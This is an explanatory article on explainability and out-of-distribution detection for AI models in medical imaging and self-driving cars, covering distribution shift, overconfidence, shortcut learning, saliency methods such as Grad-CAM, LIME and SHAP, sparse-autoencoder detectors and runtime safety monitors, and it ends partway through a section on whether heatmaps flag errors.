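# Explainability for unforeseen situations in medicine and transport: testing failure cases and revising systems after errors

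## What is an unforeseen case, and what can an explanation say about it?

Explainability research tries to establish why an AI model produced a given output. This matters most where a wrong output can injure someone, as in medicine and road transport. Radiologists already use AI to read mammograms and flag bleeding in the brain, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for physicians by Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli and colleagues (2026). Companies such as Wayve run learned driving models on public streets, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026). People want explanations for different reasons, which are much the same in hospitals as in driving. For driving, *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) lists developers who need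 to debug, users who need to know how far to rely on the car, and insurers and regulators who have to settle liability after a crash.

All these systems learn from examples. Engineers give a network X-rays labelled with a diagnosis, or camera footage paired with the path a human driver took, and adjust the network's internal numbers until its outputs match. The training distribution is the range of cases from which those examples come and how often each kind occurs. For example, CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays from Stanford, contains many cases of pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) and relatively few of pneumothorax (a lung collapsed by leaked air). About three quarters of nuScenes, a standard driving dataset, is straight driving. Even driving datasets with dozens of object categories lack the rare examples needed to test a model on strange events, according to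 the workshop paper *2COOOL* (2025).

### Two ways for a case to be new

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The shift can be in the inputs x, the correct answers y, or the relationship between them.

In a shift of appearance, which the literature calls covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the correct answer for a given input, p(y|x), stays the same. When a hospital buys a new scanner, the greys and sharpness of its images change, but an image of a collapsed lung should still be labelled as one. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) traces such shifts to scanners, imaging protocols and patient populations. On the road, snow can cover the lane markings without changing where the lanes are. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge,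 Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the examples of a vision model trained by day and used at night, and of rain or fog heavier than the designers planned for.

The other possibility is semantic shift, where the input is a new kind of thing and the correct answer is not among those the model has learned. For example, a patient may have a disease that nobody had described when the training images were collected, or a lorry may be lying on its side across a motorway. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when the training data contained few or no examples of its kind.

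The lorry is a borderline example because its wheels and cab appear in the training data, though never at that angle. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats familiar elements in unexpected arrangements as a separate problem, and gives the example of a truck carrying a large poster of a mountain landscape. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that nobody can fix an absolute boundary between familiar and unforeseen cases in advance, because doing so would presuppose a perfect detector.

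The boundary also does not coincide with a system's operating scope, meaning the roads, weather and other conditions in which it is allowed to work. Hodge and colleagues illustrate this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign is outside the scope of a car built for Europe, and the manufacturer can exclude it by keeping the car in Europe. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the scope, and the car will eventually encounter it.

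### Why the model answers anyway

A classifier computes a raw score for every category on its list, then converts the scores into percentages. Usually no category stands for "none of these". The same is true of driving software that labels every pixel of the camera image as road, car, person and so on. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *VOLA* that such a model can only ignore a fallen mattress, absorb it into the background or force it into the nearest known class. An end-to-end driving model, a single network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path, has the same limitation. Gagvani and colleagues built one that drafts a set of candidate paths, gives each a penalty score and always picks the path with the lowest score.

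That explains the model's answer but not its confidence. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) gives a reason for the confidence, based on the arithmetic of a very common type of network. The network's output is piecewise linear, meaning that it consists of flat pieces joined at creases. An input that moves away from the training data in a straight line eventually stays on one piece. Every raw score then changes at a constant rate, and the gap between the top score and the rest almost always keeps growing. With two categories, a gap of g gives a confidence of 1/(1+e^−g), which is 88% for a gap of 2, 98% for a gap of 4 and 99.995% for a gap of 10. Confidence can therefore rise as inputs get further from the data the model learned from. The result doesn't predict the confidence for any particular X-ray,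 because pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far an image can be from the training data.

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes two tests of a model built by Harrison.ai, a radiology company. In the first, the company used an image generator to make a realistic X-ray of an apple in a human chest. The model reported a left breast prosthesis and kept that answer with high confidence when challenged. In the second, the company gave the model Röntgen's historic X-ray of a hand with a deliberately off-topic question. The model answered correctly, but its confidence fell to 0.76, from above 0.80 on ordinary clinical cases. In these two trials, the score dropped only when the answer was correct. Two hand-picked images cannot give an error rate, and Harrison.ai describes the score as uncalibrated.

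The same problem occurs with more ordinary errors. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on CheXpert and tested them on about 1,800 X-rays from another hospital system. When the networks were wrong about pneumothorax, their mean confidence was still 0.79 and 0.83. The team then applied a standard remedy, temperature scaling, which divides the raw scores by a constant fitted on CheXpert data. Both networks had been underconfident on CheXpert, so the constant was below 1 and pushed every output towards the extremes. On the X-rays from the other hospital system, mean confidence in wrong outputs rose for both networks and both diseases studied.

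### Measuring whether a score catches errors

Confidence might still be useful if it tended to be lower for wrong outputs than for right ones. Failure detection ranks a model's outputs by how likely each is to be wrong, without knowing the right answers. The usual measure is AUROC, which here is the chance that a random wrong output is ranked as more likely to be wrong than a random right one.

In an invented example, a model has read six X-rays, three of them wrongly, and some method has given each reading a suspicion score. The wrong readings score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the right ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. There are nine ways to pair a wrong reading with a right one. The wrong reading has the higher score in seven of them, all except 0.6 with 0.7 and 0.4 with 0.7, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

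AUROC does not determine which threshold to use. In this example, a hospital that sends every reading scored above 0.5 to a second reader would catch two of the three errors, miss the one scored 0.4, and recheck one correct reading.

The same measure can grade the diagnosis itself, using diseased and healthy scans instead of wrong and right readings. In the study by Zhang, Lam and colleagues, one network's score for pneumothorax fell from 0.935 at the home hospital to 0.810 at the other, while the second network's fell from 0.914 to 0.836, so the network that did better at home did worse away. I would not rely on that reversal, because the home test had just 202 images and the two networks' error margins overlap at both hospitals. The evidence for the drop is stronger, since the margins at home and away do not overlap in three of the four combinations of network and disease. Some of the drop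 may come from differences in how the two datasets label disease rather than from a change of scanner.

### Shortcuts

A model can also fail on a case that looks ordinary. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the term "shortcuts" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. These rules typically rely on a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but has no real bearing on the task. Durak and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax models that rely on the chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. Such a model does well on patients who are already being treated but badly on those who still need treatment. Other chest models have relied on signs that the image came from a portable scanner, and mammogram models have relied on how images from one manufacturer's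 machines look.

In driving, the best-known shortcut is to rely on the car's own motion. If the car keeps moving as before in most of the training data, a model can usually guess well by predicting that it will continue. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) notes that models can reach competitive driving scores from the car's own state and the navigation instruction alone, with no view of the road. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, call this driving by inertia. When they set the speed input of a model named VAD to zero, its average path error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres.

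The second result shows that the models depend on speed, but some of that dependence is legitimate, because any planner needs to know how fast the car is going. Even the model that Tang and colleagues designed to resist the shortcut went from 0.47 to 4.08 metres. The scores achieved without a camera are better evidence that the benchmarks reward the shortcut.

### Four families of explanation

**Saliency maps.** A saliency map is a heatmap showing which parts of an input image influenced a chosen output of a trained model. Grad-CAM, among the most widely used methods, works backwards from that output to the network's last image-processing layer and estimates how strongly each region there contributed. The resulting map is coarse and doesn't show how the model interpreted each region. *Driving the Wrong Way* (Motzkus and Bernhard, 2026) stresses this second limit for driving, where several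 things influence a decision at once and the map highlights the most prominent. Harrison.ai's heatmap for the chest X-ray located the source of the error, the apple, but a real prosthesis would have produced much the same heatmap.

A counterfactual is a copy of an input, or of the model's internal state, with one thing changed. The difference between the model's outputs for the original and the copy shows whether that change mattered. Gagvani and colleagues used an image-editing model to alter traffic lights and stop signs in road scenes while holding the car's past motion and route fixed, so any change inside the driving model had to come from the picture. One can also start with a desired output and look for the change that would produce it, such as what would have to differ in a high-risk mammogram for the model to call it low-risk. Either way, the edit has to be realistic, because an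 unrealistic one creates a second unforeseen case and muddles the comparison.

**Named-concept methods** are used to test whether a model uses a property that people can name, such as spiky edges on a lung nodule. They take example images with and without the property and find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates the two groups. They then measure how well the property can be read from that activity, or how much it affects the output.

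A model does not necessarily use a concept that can be read from its internal state. Harrison.ai found directions inside a model for 17 chest findings, which separated unseen examples with a mean AUROC of 0.873. It then added or subtracted each direction and measured the effect on the score of the word for that finding. Subtracting lowered the score for all 17 findings. Adding raised it at both strengths tested for only eight, and lowered it for pneumothorax. The larger difficulty with unforeseen cases is that somebody has to think of a concept before looking for its direction.

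**Sparse autoencoders.** A sparse autoencoder, which needs no such list, is a second network that rewrites the internal activity of the first as a few active features out of many. Researchers use it because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. It approximates an activity vector x of d numbers as x ≈ Dz, where D is a dictionary of m patterns, m is larger than d, and nearly all entries of z are zero. Training minimises the squared error between x and its reconstruction, often keeping only the k largest entries of z.

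The features have no names, so researchers name each one by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and identifying what they have in common. They can then turn the feature up or down and see whether the planned path changes. This method is meant to show what the model has learned to represent, including things nobody thought to ask about. But the autoencoder also has a training distribution, and it will represent an unfamiliar scene using the features it already has.

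### Plausible and faithful

An explanation is plausible if it convinces a knowledgeable reader, and faithful if it reports what determined the output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) that researchers repeatedly confused the two and should define and test faithfulness separately, treating it as a matter of degree.

Durak and colleagues explain that a heatmap highlighting the chest drain may look absurd but still be faithful to what the model computed, in which case it is valuable because it exposes the model's shortcut. They worry more about a heatmap that highlights the diseased area but reflects little of what the model computed, since nobody can tell it from a faithful one by looking.

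The explanation needs a different test, and *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) sets the condition that this test must be able to refute it. If the heatmap marks the drain, erasing the drain should change the output, and if the output stays the same, the heatmap was wrong. No single test is conclusive, though. Researchers use several proxies for faithfulness that rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that their results vary across tasks and models.

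An explanation can be perfectly faithful even when the output is wrong. The apple caused the report of a prosthesis, so a faithful explanation would point to it, but readers would have to know that the object was an apple to recognize the mistake.

### From an error to a repair

Explanations are useful as part of a longer process of finding a failure, establishing its cause, revising the system, and checking that the revision fixed the failure and broke nothing else.

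In the chest drain example, an auditor splits the test cases into patients with and without a drain and finds that the model misses collapsed lungs in those without one. The model may be relying on the drain as a shortcut, or the untreated collapses may be harder for anyone to see because they tend to be smaller. Erasing the drain from images of treated patients helps to decide between these explanations, because it leaves the lung unchanged. If the model is relying on the drain, developers can add untreated cases to the training data. If the collapses are too faint, developers may need sharper images or a narrower statement of what the product is for.

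Hodge and colleagues describe the same return to earlier steps in safety engineering. When a model fails its tests, the team goes back to gather more data or rewrite the requirements. After release, monitoring checks whether the original assumptions still hold, and an update strategy specifies how to respond to an alarm. Motzkus and Bernhard carried out a small version of this process in the laboratory. They identified internal features associated with bad driving, suppressed them and scored the driving again. The results improved for collisions, staying on the road and obeying traffic lights.

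The last check needs fresh cases of the kind that failed, because a model can memorise the ones used for the repair. It also needs cases that the earlier version handled correctly, to detect regressions, which are errors the update introduces on those cases. An average score can easily hide them. For example, an update that corrects errors on thirty untreated patients but introduces errors on ten treated ones still raises the total number of correct cases by twenty.

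## Can a system recognise an input unlike its training data?

Engineers build out-of-distribution detectors to prevent some failures by flagging inputs unlike the training data, so that a doctor can read the scan or the car can slow down. A detector scores each input and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. It does not check the model's answer, so it can flag an unfamiliar image that the model got right or miss a familiar one that it got wrong.

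### Output probabilities and distances

The simplest detector raises an alarm when the model's top output probability is low. This requires almost no extra computation, because the model calculates that probability anyway. But networks can assign high probabilities to inputs far from their training data, and converting raw scores into probabilities also discards information. With two categories, raw scores of 8 and 2 give a top probability of 99.8%, and so do scores of 3 and −3, although the lower scores may mean that the input contains little of what the network normally responds to. Some detectors therefore use the largest raw score instead.

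The choice of score can make a large difference. In *When Confidence Lacks Concepts*, Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trained a network to tell healthy retinas from those with abnormal new blood vessels, then gave it scans of two other eye conditions. Using the network's top probability to tell unfamiliar scans from familiar ones gave an AUROC of 0.518, barely better than guessing. Using its largest raw score gave 0.838.

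Other detectors measure distance inside the network. Each layer turns an image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space of many dimensions. Engineers run the training images through the network and compute two things from the resulting points. One is the mean μ of each category. The other is the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a new input at point z, the Mahalanobis distance from a category is

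D(z) = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

and the detector uses the distance to the nearest category.

In an invented example, two numbers that vary independently describe each image. Across the training images, their means are 10 and 5 and their variances are 16 and 1. Input A, at (18, 5), is 8 units from the mean, and its distance scaled by the variances is √(8²/16) = 2. Input B, at (10, 8), is only 3 units from the mean, but its scaled distance is √(3²/1) = 3. B counts as more unusual because the training images vary less in the second number than in the first.

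Another approach is to train a separate network to redraw images like those in the training data, then measure how badly it redraws the new one. This can be slow. Anthony and colleagues timed a Mahalanobis detector at 12 milliseconds per image and one that redraws images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) at 4.8 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 67 metres.

### Where to put the threshold

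Engineers often set the threshold using familiar inputs alone, at the score that lets 95% of them through. This fixes the false alarm rate at about 5%, but the miss rate still depends on inputs that nobody has seen yet. With that threshold, the Mahalanobis detector in the retinal study accepted 28% of the unfamiliar scans. If 10 scans in 1,000 showed an unfamiliar disease, such a detector would flag about 7 of them, along with about 50 ordinary scans.

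Even a complete inventory of the training data would not show which inputs are unfamiliar to a model. Hodge and colleagues point out that a traffic sign detector can fail to learn a sign that appears in its training images, because engineers tuned the training for the best overall score.

Researchers also disagree about which inputs a detector should flag. Some argue that a good model should cope with any change of appearance, so detectors should look only for new kinds of thing. Anthony and colleagues reject this view for high-risk uses. They argue that a change of appearance can hide the visual signs a diagnosis needs, in which case a correct answer is a coincidence. Because such changes range from harmless to disabling, they define "unfamiliar" separately for each experiment.

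### The invisible gorilla

In tests by Anthony and colleagues, detectors usually found unfamiliar objects more easily when the objects resembled the part of the image that mattered for the model's task. One would instead expect an object to be easier to detect the less it resembles the training data. The researchers named their finding the Invisible Gorilla Effect, after a psychology experiment in which people counting passes between basketball players in white often failed to notice someone in a black gorilla suit. Later studies found that people also notice an unexpected object more often when it resembles what they are watching.

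In their main experiment, Anthony and colleagues trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign on 25,266 photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They then tested detectors on photographs that had ink or charts, and labelled the ink and charts in 11,355 images by colour. The average lesion is reddish brown, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. The full study tested 40 detection methods on 7 benchmarks, which also included chest X-rays and photographs of pills and metal nuts.

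On the skin images, detectors that use the network's internal activity lost 0.071 of AUROC on average when the colour differed from the lesion's. Those that use the network's output lost 0.015, but many of them started from a lower AUROC. On colour charts, the top output probability had an AUROC of 0.57 for similar colours and 0.55 for dissimilar ones, while the Mahalanobis detector had 0.97 and 0.95. The inks that were hard to detect also reduced diagnostic accuracy, purple by 20 percentage points and black by 9.

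The headline figure needs some caution, partly because only 22 images had red ink alone, compared with 839 with black. The team found a consistent difference between red and green ink across 25 trained networks, which rules out chance in the training. But the team tested all 25 on the same few red images, so the difference could still reflect chance in those images. The colour charts provide 947 images in similar colours, and on those the gap for the Mahalanobis detector was just 0.013. The scores are also optimistic because the team chose the best settings, including the network layer, for each kind of artefact, which a hospital cannot do for an artefact it has not seen. At some layers, red ink was no easier to detect than black or purple.

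Colour might also have been a proxy for something else, such as a particular clinic's camera. To check, the team made counterfactuals by recolouring the charts while keeping their texture. Turning red, orange and yellow charts black lowered the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC from 0.967 to 0.938, while giving green, blue, black and grey charts the average lesion colour raised it from 0.954 to 0.961.

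The X-ray experiment is more convincing because it changed what the networks learned to detect. The team trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart, which looks bright on an X-ray, and then added small squares to the test images. AUROC fell by 6.31% on average as the squares went from bright to dark. With networks trained on copies in which the heart was dark, AUROC instead fell by 4.28% as the squares went from dark to bright.

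The proposed cause is that the Mahalanobis formula gives some colour changes little weight, as it did with input A in the example above. If a change moves an image's point in a direction in which the training images already vary a lot, the formula divides the change by a large variance. Anthony and colleagues split the network's activity into directions and measured how well each one distinguished similar from dissimilar colours. Directions with more variance tended to do this better, with a correlation of 0.47. That supports the explanation but leaves much of the pattern unexplained. Some detectors that never use the diagnostic network showed drops of similar size, so part of the effect may come from the images rather than from the features that network detects.

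The team tried two remedies. The first randomly varied the colours of the training images. The second removed the five directions most sensitive to colour before computing the distance. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC on ink marks changed as follows.

| Remedy | Red ink | Green, purple or black ink |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.770 | 0.636 |
| Light colour variation in training | 0.856 | 0.709 |
| Heavy colour variation in training | 0.873 | 0.752 |
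| Removal of five directions | 0.775 | 0.758 |

Removing the directions nearly closed the gap, which is why Anthony and colleagues favour it. Yet light colour variation improved detection of both groups and lowered diagnostic accuracy by only 0.1 points. Heavy variation did nearly as well on the difficult inks but lowered accuracy by 5.5 points. Neither remedy helped every detector: colour variation made several output-based detectors worse at finding red ink, and removing directions made one of the distance-based detectors worse on every test. Removing ten directions instead of five cut the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC for red ink to 0.537. The team also had to know that colour was the problem, since they used images of colour charts to find the five directions.

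### Detectors that show which concepts are missing

A distance reveals that an input is unusual but not in what respect. Two methods from 2026 use sparse autoencoders to give more detail.

Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trained a separate autoencoder for each of several layers of an image classifier. For every category they stored the average pattern of active features. When a new image arrives, the classifier picks a category, and the detector compares the image's active features z with that category's average μ by cosine similarity:

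s = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

The similarity depends on which features are active and in what proportions, not on their overall strength. The detector averages the similarity over the layers and raises an alarm when the average is low.

The team used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs in 1,000 categories, as the familiar data. On eight sets of images from outside those categories, the new method's mean AUROC was 0.924 with one type of classifier, compared with 0.894 for the best of seven earlier methods. With another type, the means were 0.896 and 0.893. The new method's results with the first classifier ranged from 0.726 on the hardest set to 0.986 on handwritten digits. It also scored 0.981 on COVID-19 scans, but telling a medical scan from an everyday photograph is far easier than spotting an unfamiliar disease among other scans.

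To find out what the features represent, the team showed GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that reads images, the training images that activated each feature most and had it write a label for the feature. They then asked GPT-5.5 whether the labels of the most active features fitted each of 200 familiar and 200 unfamiliar images. The labels fitted familiar images more often, and the difference was larger in later layers. An auditor can inspect mismatches, such as a "dog" feature that is active on a picture without a dog. However, GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the labels, so its mistakes could affect both steps. Karmacharya and colleagues also warn that a mismatch in a late layer may have started earlier in the network.

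Chhetri and colleagues developed their method, called CAPS, for medical images. It disturbs the network instead of comparing patterns:

1. For each category, it finds the 20 autoencoder features with the highest average activity on training images and combines their directions into one vector, v.
2. When a new image arrives, the network predicts a category as usual.
3. CAPS adds a multiple of that category's v to the network's internal activity in the last layer and measures how much the raw score for the category changes. A large change raises the alarm.

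The method works because the network rescales its activity before computing the scores. In a simplified version where the activity is two numbers, the network rescales every point to length 1, and v points along the first axis. A familiar image has activity (10, 0), which also lies along that axis, so adding 2 in the direction of v gives (12, 0), and both points rescale to (1, 0). An unfamiliar image with activity (0, 10) moves to (2, 10), which rescales to about (0.20, 0.98) instead of (0, 1), so its score changes.

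Chhetri and colleagues tested CAPS on three kinds of medical image, each time leaving some categories out of the training data. The endoscopy network trained on only three healthy landmarks of the gut, and the tissue network trained without slides of bowel tumours or the tissue around them. The table gives each detector's AUROC and, in brackets, the share of unfamiliar images it accepted at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones.

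| Detector | Endoscopy | Retinal scans | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top output probability | 0.510 (97%) | 0.518 (96%) | 0.922 (32%) |
| Largest raw score | 0.636 (68%) | 0.838 (38%) | 0.934 (24%) |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.841 (41%) | 0.902 (28%) | 0.935 (26%) |
| CAPS | 0.796 (55%) | 0.937 (25%) | 0.953 (23%) |

CAPS did best on retinal scans and tissue slides, but it still accepted about a quarter of the images from unknown categories. On endoscopy, the Mahalanobis detector was clearly better than CAPS. Chhetri and colleagues suggest that 800 training images per category were too few for the autoencoder to find good concepts, even though they had first trained it on a larger endoscopy collection. That is a problem for a safety tool, because hospitals have the least data on rare conditions.

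A clinical expert then looked at groups of images that activated the same feature, without knowing how the team had chosen them. The expert recognised shared signs, such as the opening of the appendix, and picked out unfamiliar images that lacked them. However, the test used only one expert, and the team had deliberately selected unfamiliar images that barely activated the feature. Some of the shared signs were bile and faecal staining, which may help to locate the camera in the gut but are not the landmark itself. A detector could therefore treat a shortcut as part of what is normal.

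Both methods can show that the usual evidence for a category is absent. Neither can name a disease that the network has never learned.

### What the car does when the alarm sounds

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes several kinds of monitor that must work while a car is moving. Some look for unfamiliar inputs, while others check the planned path against the predicted movements of nearby road users and hand control to a backup system if the path looks dangerous.

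Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, tested two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One compares the objects found by a camera model with those found by a lidar model, which uses laser measurements of distance. It checks only a zone around the car that grows with speed and braking distance. The team put a box in the road that had a picture of a car on it. The camera model labelled it a truck, the lidar model recognised no vehicle, and the car made an emergency stop once the box entered the zone. With only two models, the monitor cannot use a majority vote to decide which is right, but stopping was sensible either way.

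The other monitor checks the camera image for scenes unlike the training data. In a test, an actor lay in the car's path, in a posture that did not appear in the training images. The monitor flagged the scene, the car made an emergency stop, and the system recorded the data. The team retrained the perception model on the recording and repeated the test. The model now recognised a pedestrian, so the monitor did not raise an alarm or trigger an emergency stop.

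The retraining removed the alarm, but this is an improvement only if the ordinary driving software then brakes for the person, and Aslam and colleagues do not report whether it does. They repeated the test with the same kind of scene as the recording, so the result does not show whether the model would recognise someone lying on a different road in the rain. They give no rates of misses or false alarms. They also did not test the planned switch to simpler software, which classifies lidar shapes by fixed rules and treats cylinders as pedestrians, a rule that a person lying flat may not fit.

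An unusual scene does not always require an emergency stop, so *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that judges the car's action. A model that processes images and text is given the start of a video, without the outcome, and predicts what the car should do. The monitor then compares this prediction with the car's actual movement. On 235 computer-generated clips, it was right 83.0% of the time, compared with 74.5% for a model that judged the video in one step. It caught 77% of inappropriate actions, compared with the one-step model's 54%, but it also wrongly flagged 12% of appropriate actions, compared with 7%.

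False alarms matter more in a car than in a laboratory. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that emergency braking can cause rear-end collisions if it triggers too often. Some designs therefore try a milder response first. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the driving software looks for a new path when none of its usual plans passes a safety check, and brakes cautiously if it can't find one. The braking does not have to pass the check, so it lacks the same assurance.

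*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) treats detection as evidence only for diagnosis, not for protection, unless a response is available in time. It measures delay from when outside reviewers judge the hazard to have started until the first alert that a person or system can act on. Even a prompt alert achieves little if the response is wrong, as when a robotaxi detected flood water and drove on. A hospital usually has more time to respond, because a flagged scan can wait for a radiologist, but it needs enough radiologists to also read the ordinary scans that the detector flags by mistake.

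## Does a heatmap show that a diagnosis is wrong?

Some radiology software shows a heatmap beside each diagnosis so that a doctor can notice when the model relied on the wrong part of the image. These maps can warn of an error only if the maps for wrong diagnoses differ from the maps for right ones. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) tested this on chest X-rays from three sites. Adding the maps to the model's own confidence barely improved error detection, and at one site it made detection worse.

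### How Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP work

The three methods in that study measure different things. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016), uses the last image-processing layer of a network. That layer holds a stack of coarse grids called channels, each recording where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for a diagnosis would rise if each cell of a channel became slightly more active, then averages the result over the channel's cells. This average is the channel's weight, α. The map is the weighted sum of the channels A, with negative values set to zero:

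map = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …)

Suppose there are two channels of four cells each. The first has an activity of 4 in its top left cell and a weight of 2, and the second has an activity of 4 in its bottom right cell and a weight of −1. The weighted sum is 8 at the top left, −4 at the bottom right and 0 elsewhere. The map shows only the 8, so it leaves out the evidence against the diagnosis. The map also has no more detail than the grid. One of the networks that Chapagai and colleagues trained reduces an X-ray 320 pixels wide to a grid of 10 × 10 cells, each covering 32 × 32 pixels.

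LIME needs no access to the inside of the model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the image into patches of similar pixels.
2. Make many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Fit a linear formula g that predicts the model's output f from which patches are visible, by minimising Σ π(z)[f(z) − g(z)]² over the copies z. The weight π is larger for copies that resemble the original.

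A patch's importance is its coefficient in g. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) stresses that the explanation is uncertain because the copies are random. Patches also cannot represent a property of the whole image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro". A medical model that relied on the overall grey tone of a scanner's images would pose the same problem.

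SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the parts of an input as the team and the model's output as the winnings. The share of part i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

Here n is the number of parts, the sum runs over every set S that leaves out part i, and f(S) is the model's expected output when only the parts in S are known. The factorials make φᵢ the average effect of revealing part i, taken over every order of revealing the parts. In practice, software fills the hidden parts with values from a set of background images and estimates the average from a sample.

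These methods can give different results for the same model. For example, suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.9 to a collapsed lung if either the edge of the lung or a chest drain is visible, and 0.1 if both are hidden.

- Occlusion, a simpler method that hides one region at a time, gives both regions an importance of 0, because hiding either one alone changes nothing.
- SHAP gives each region 0.4. Whichever region comes first raises the output by 0.8 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.4 over the two orders.
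- LIME's answer depends on the weights. If the full image has a weight of 1, each copy with one hidden region 0.5 and the copy with both hidden 0.1, the fitted formula gives each region 0.16.

All of these numbers are calculated correctly. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many apparent failures of such methods to a choice the researchers did not state, such as what to substitute for a missing part of the input.

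The disagreement can be much larger on real images. In *When Explanations Lie*, a MICCAI Educational Challenge tutorial for students of medical imaging, a small network learned to recognise pneumonia from children's X-rays, each with a bright square in a corner that depended on the diagnosis. The network got every marked test image right but only 67% of unmarked ones, so it had learned to rely on the squares. On one marked image, occlusion placed nearly 100% of the importance on the square and Grad-CAM placed 2%. The square covered 1.6% of the image, so Grad-CAM gave it little more than an even spread would have. Occlusion had an advantage because the patch it used to cover parts of the image was exactly the size of the square.

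### What earlier tests found

A heatmap can look convincing because it follows the outlines in the image, whatever the model has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested for this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. A map that explains what the network learned should change. Grad-CAM maps did, as did maps of plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM barely changed, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which involves no learning. Selvaraju and colleagues had recommended Guided Grad-CAM for its fine detail.

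*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of this test depends on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version in which each image contained several objects and only one determined the label. Passing also shows only that a map depends on the model. Both models in the study by Chapagai and colleagues passed with Grad-CAM.

Researchers have also tested whether heatmaps expose a shortcut that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays after adding a hospital tag to every image of a child before puberty. Heatmaps of tagged images highlighted the tag. But someone who does not suspect the tag may look only at untagged images, and the heatmaps of those images gave no clear sign of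 the problem. Heatmaps also highlighted the tag for networks that did not rely on it, which would be a false alarm. When the shortcut was a blurred background, it was hard to detect even for someone looking for it.

The team then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a model that classified dog breeds. No group clearly rejected the faulty models without a warning about shortcuts, whichever type of explanation the group received. When warned, only the group given explanations that used named concepts clearly rejected them.

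Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, disputed part of this conclusion. They trained a second network to tell from a heatmap whether the model behind it relied on a shortcut. On simple drawn shapes, it was right 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the shortcut, compared with 50% for guessing. Maps can therefore contain information that people overlook. However, half of the 140 models used to train the second network relied on the same shortcut it was later tested on, whereas the shortcut was new to the people.

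### Three sites, 303,768 decisions

These tests all look for faults in a model as a whole, but a doctor with one patient needs to know whether one output is wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested that directly. They used X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States to train a DenseNet (a convolutional network) and a vision transformer, which divides the image into small squares and relates them to one another. They then tested both models on 21,834 other NIH X-rays, 720 from Stanford and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each X-ray had 12 possible findings, or 8 at Stanford, so each model made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions.

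A model reported a finding when its output exceeded a threshold set on NIH data. Between 47% and 66% of reported findings were wrong, depending on the model and site, so there were many errors to detect.

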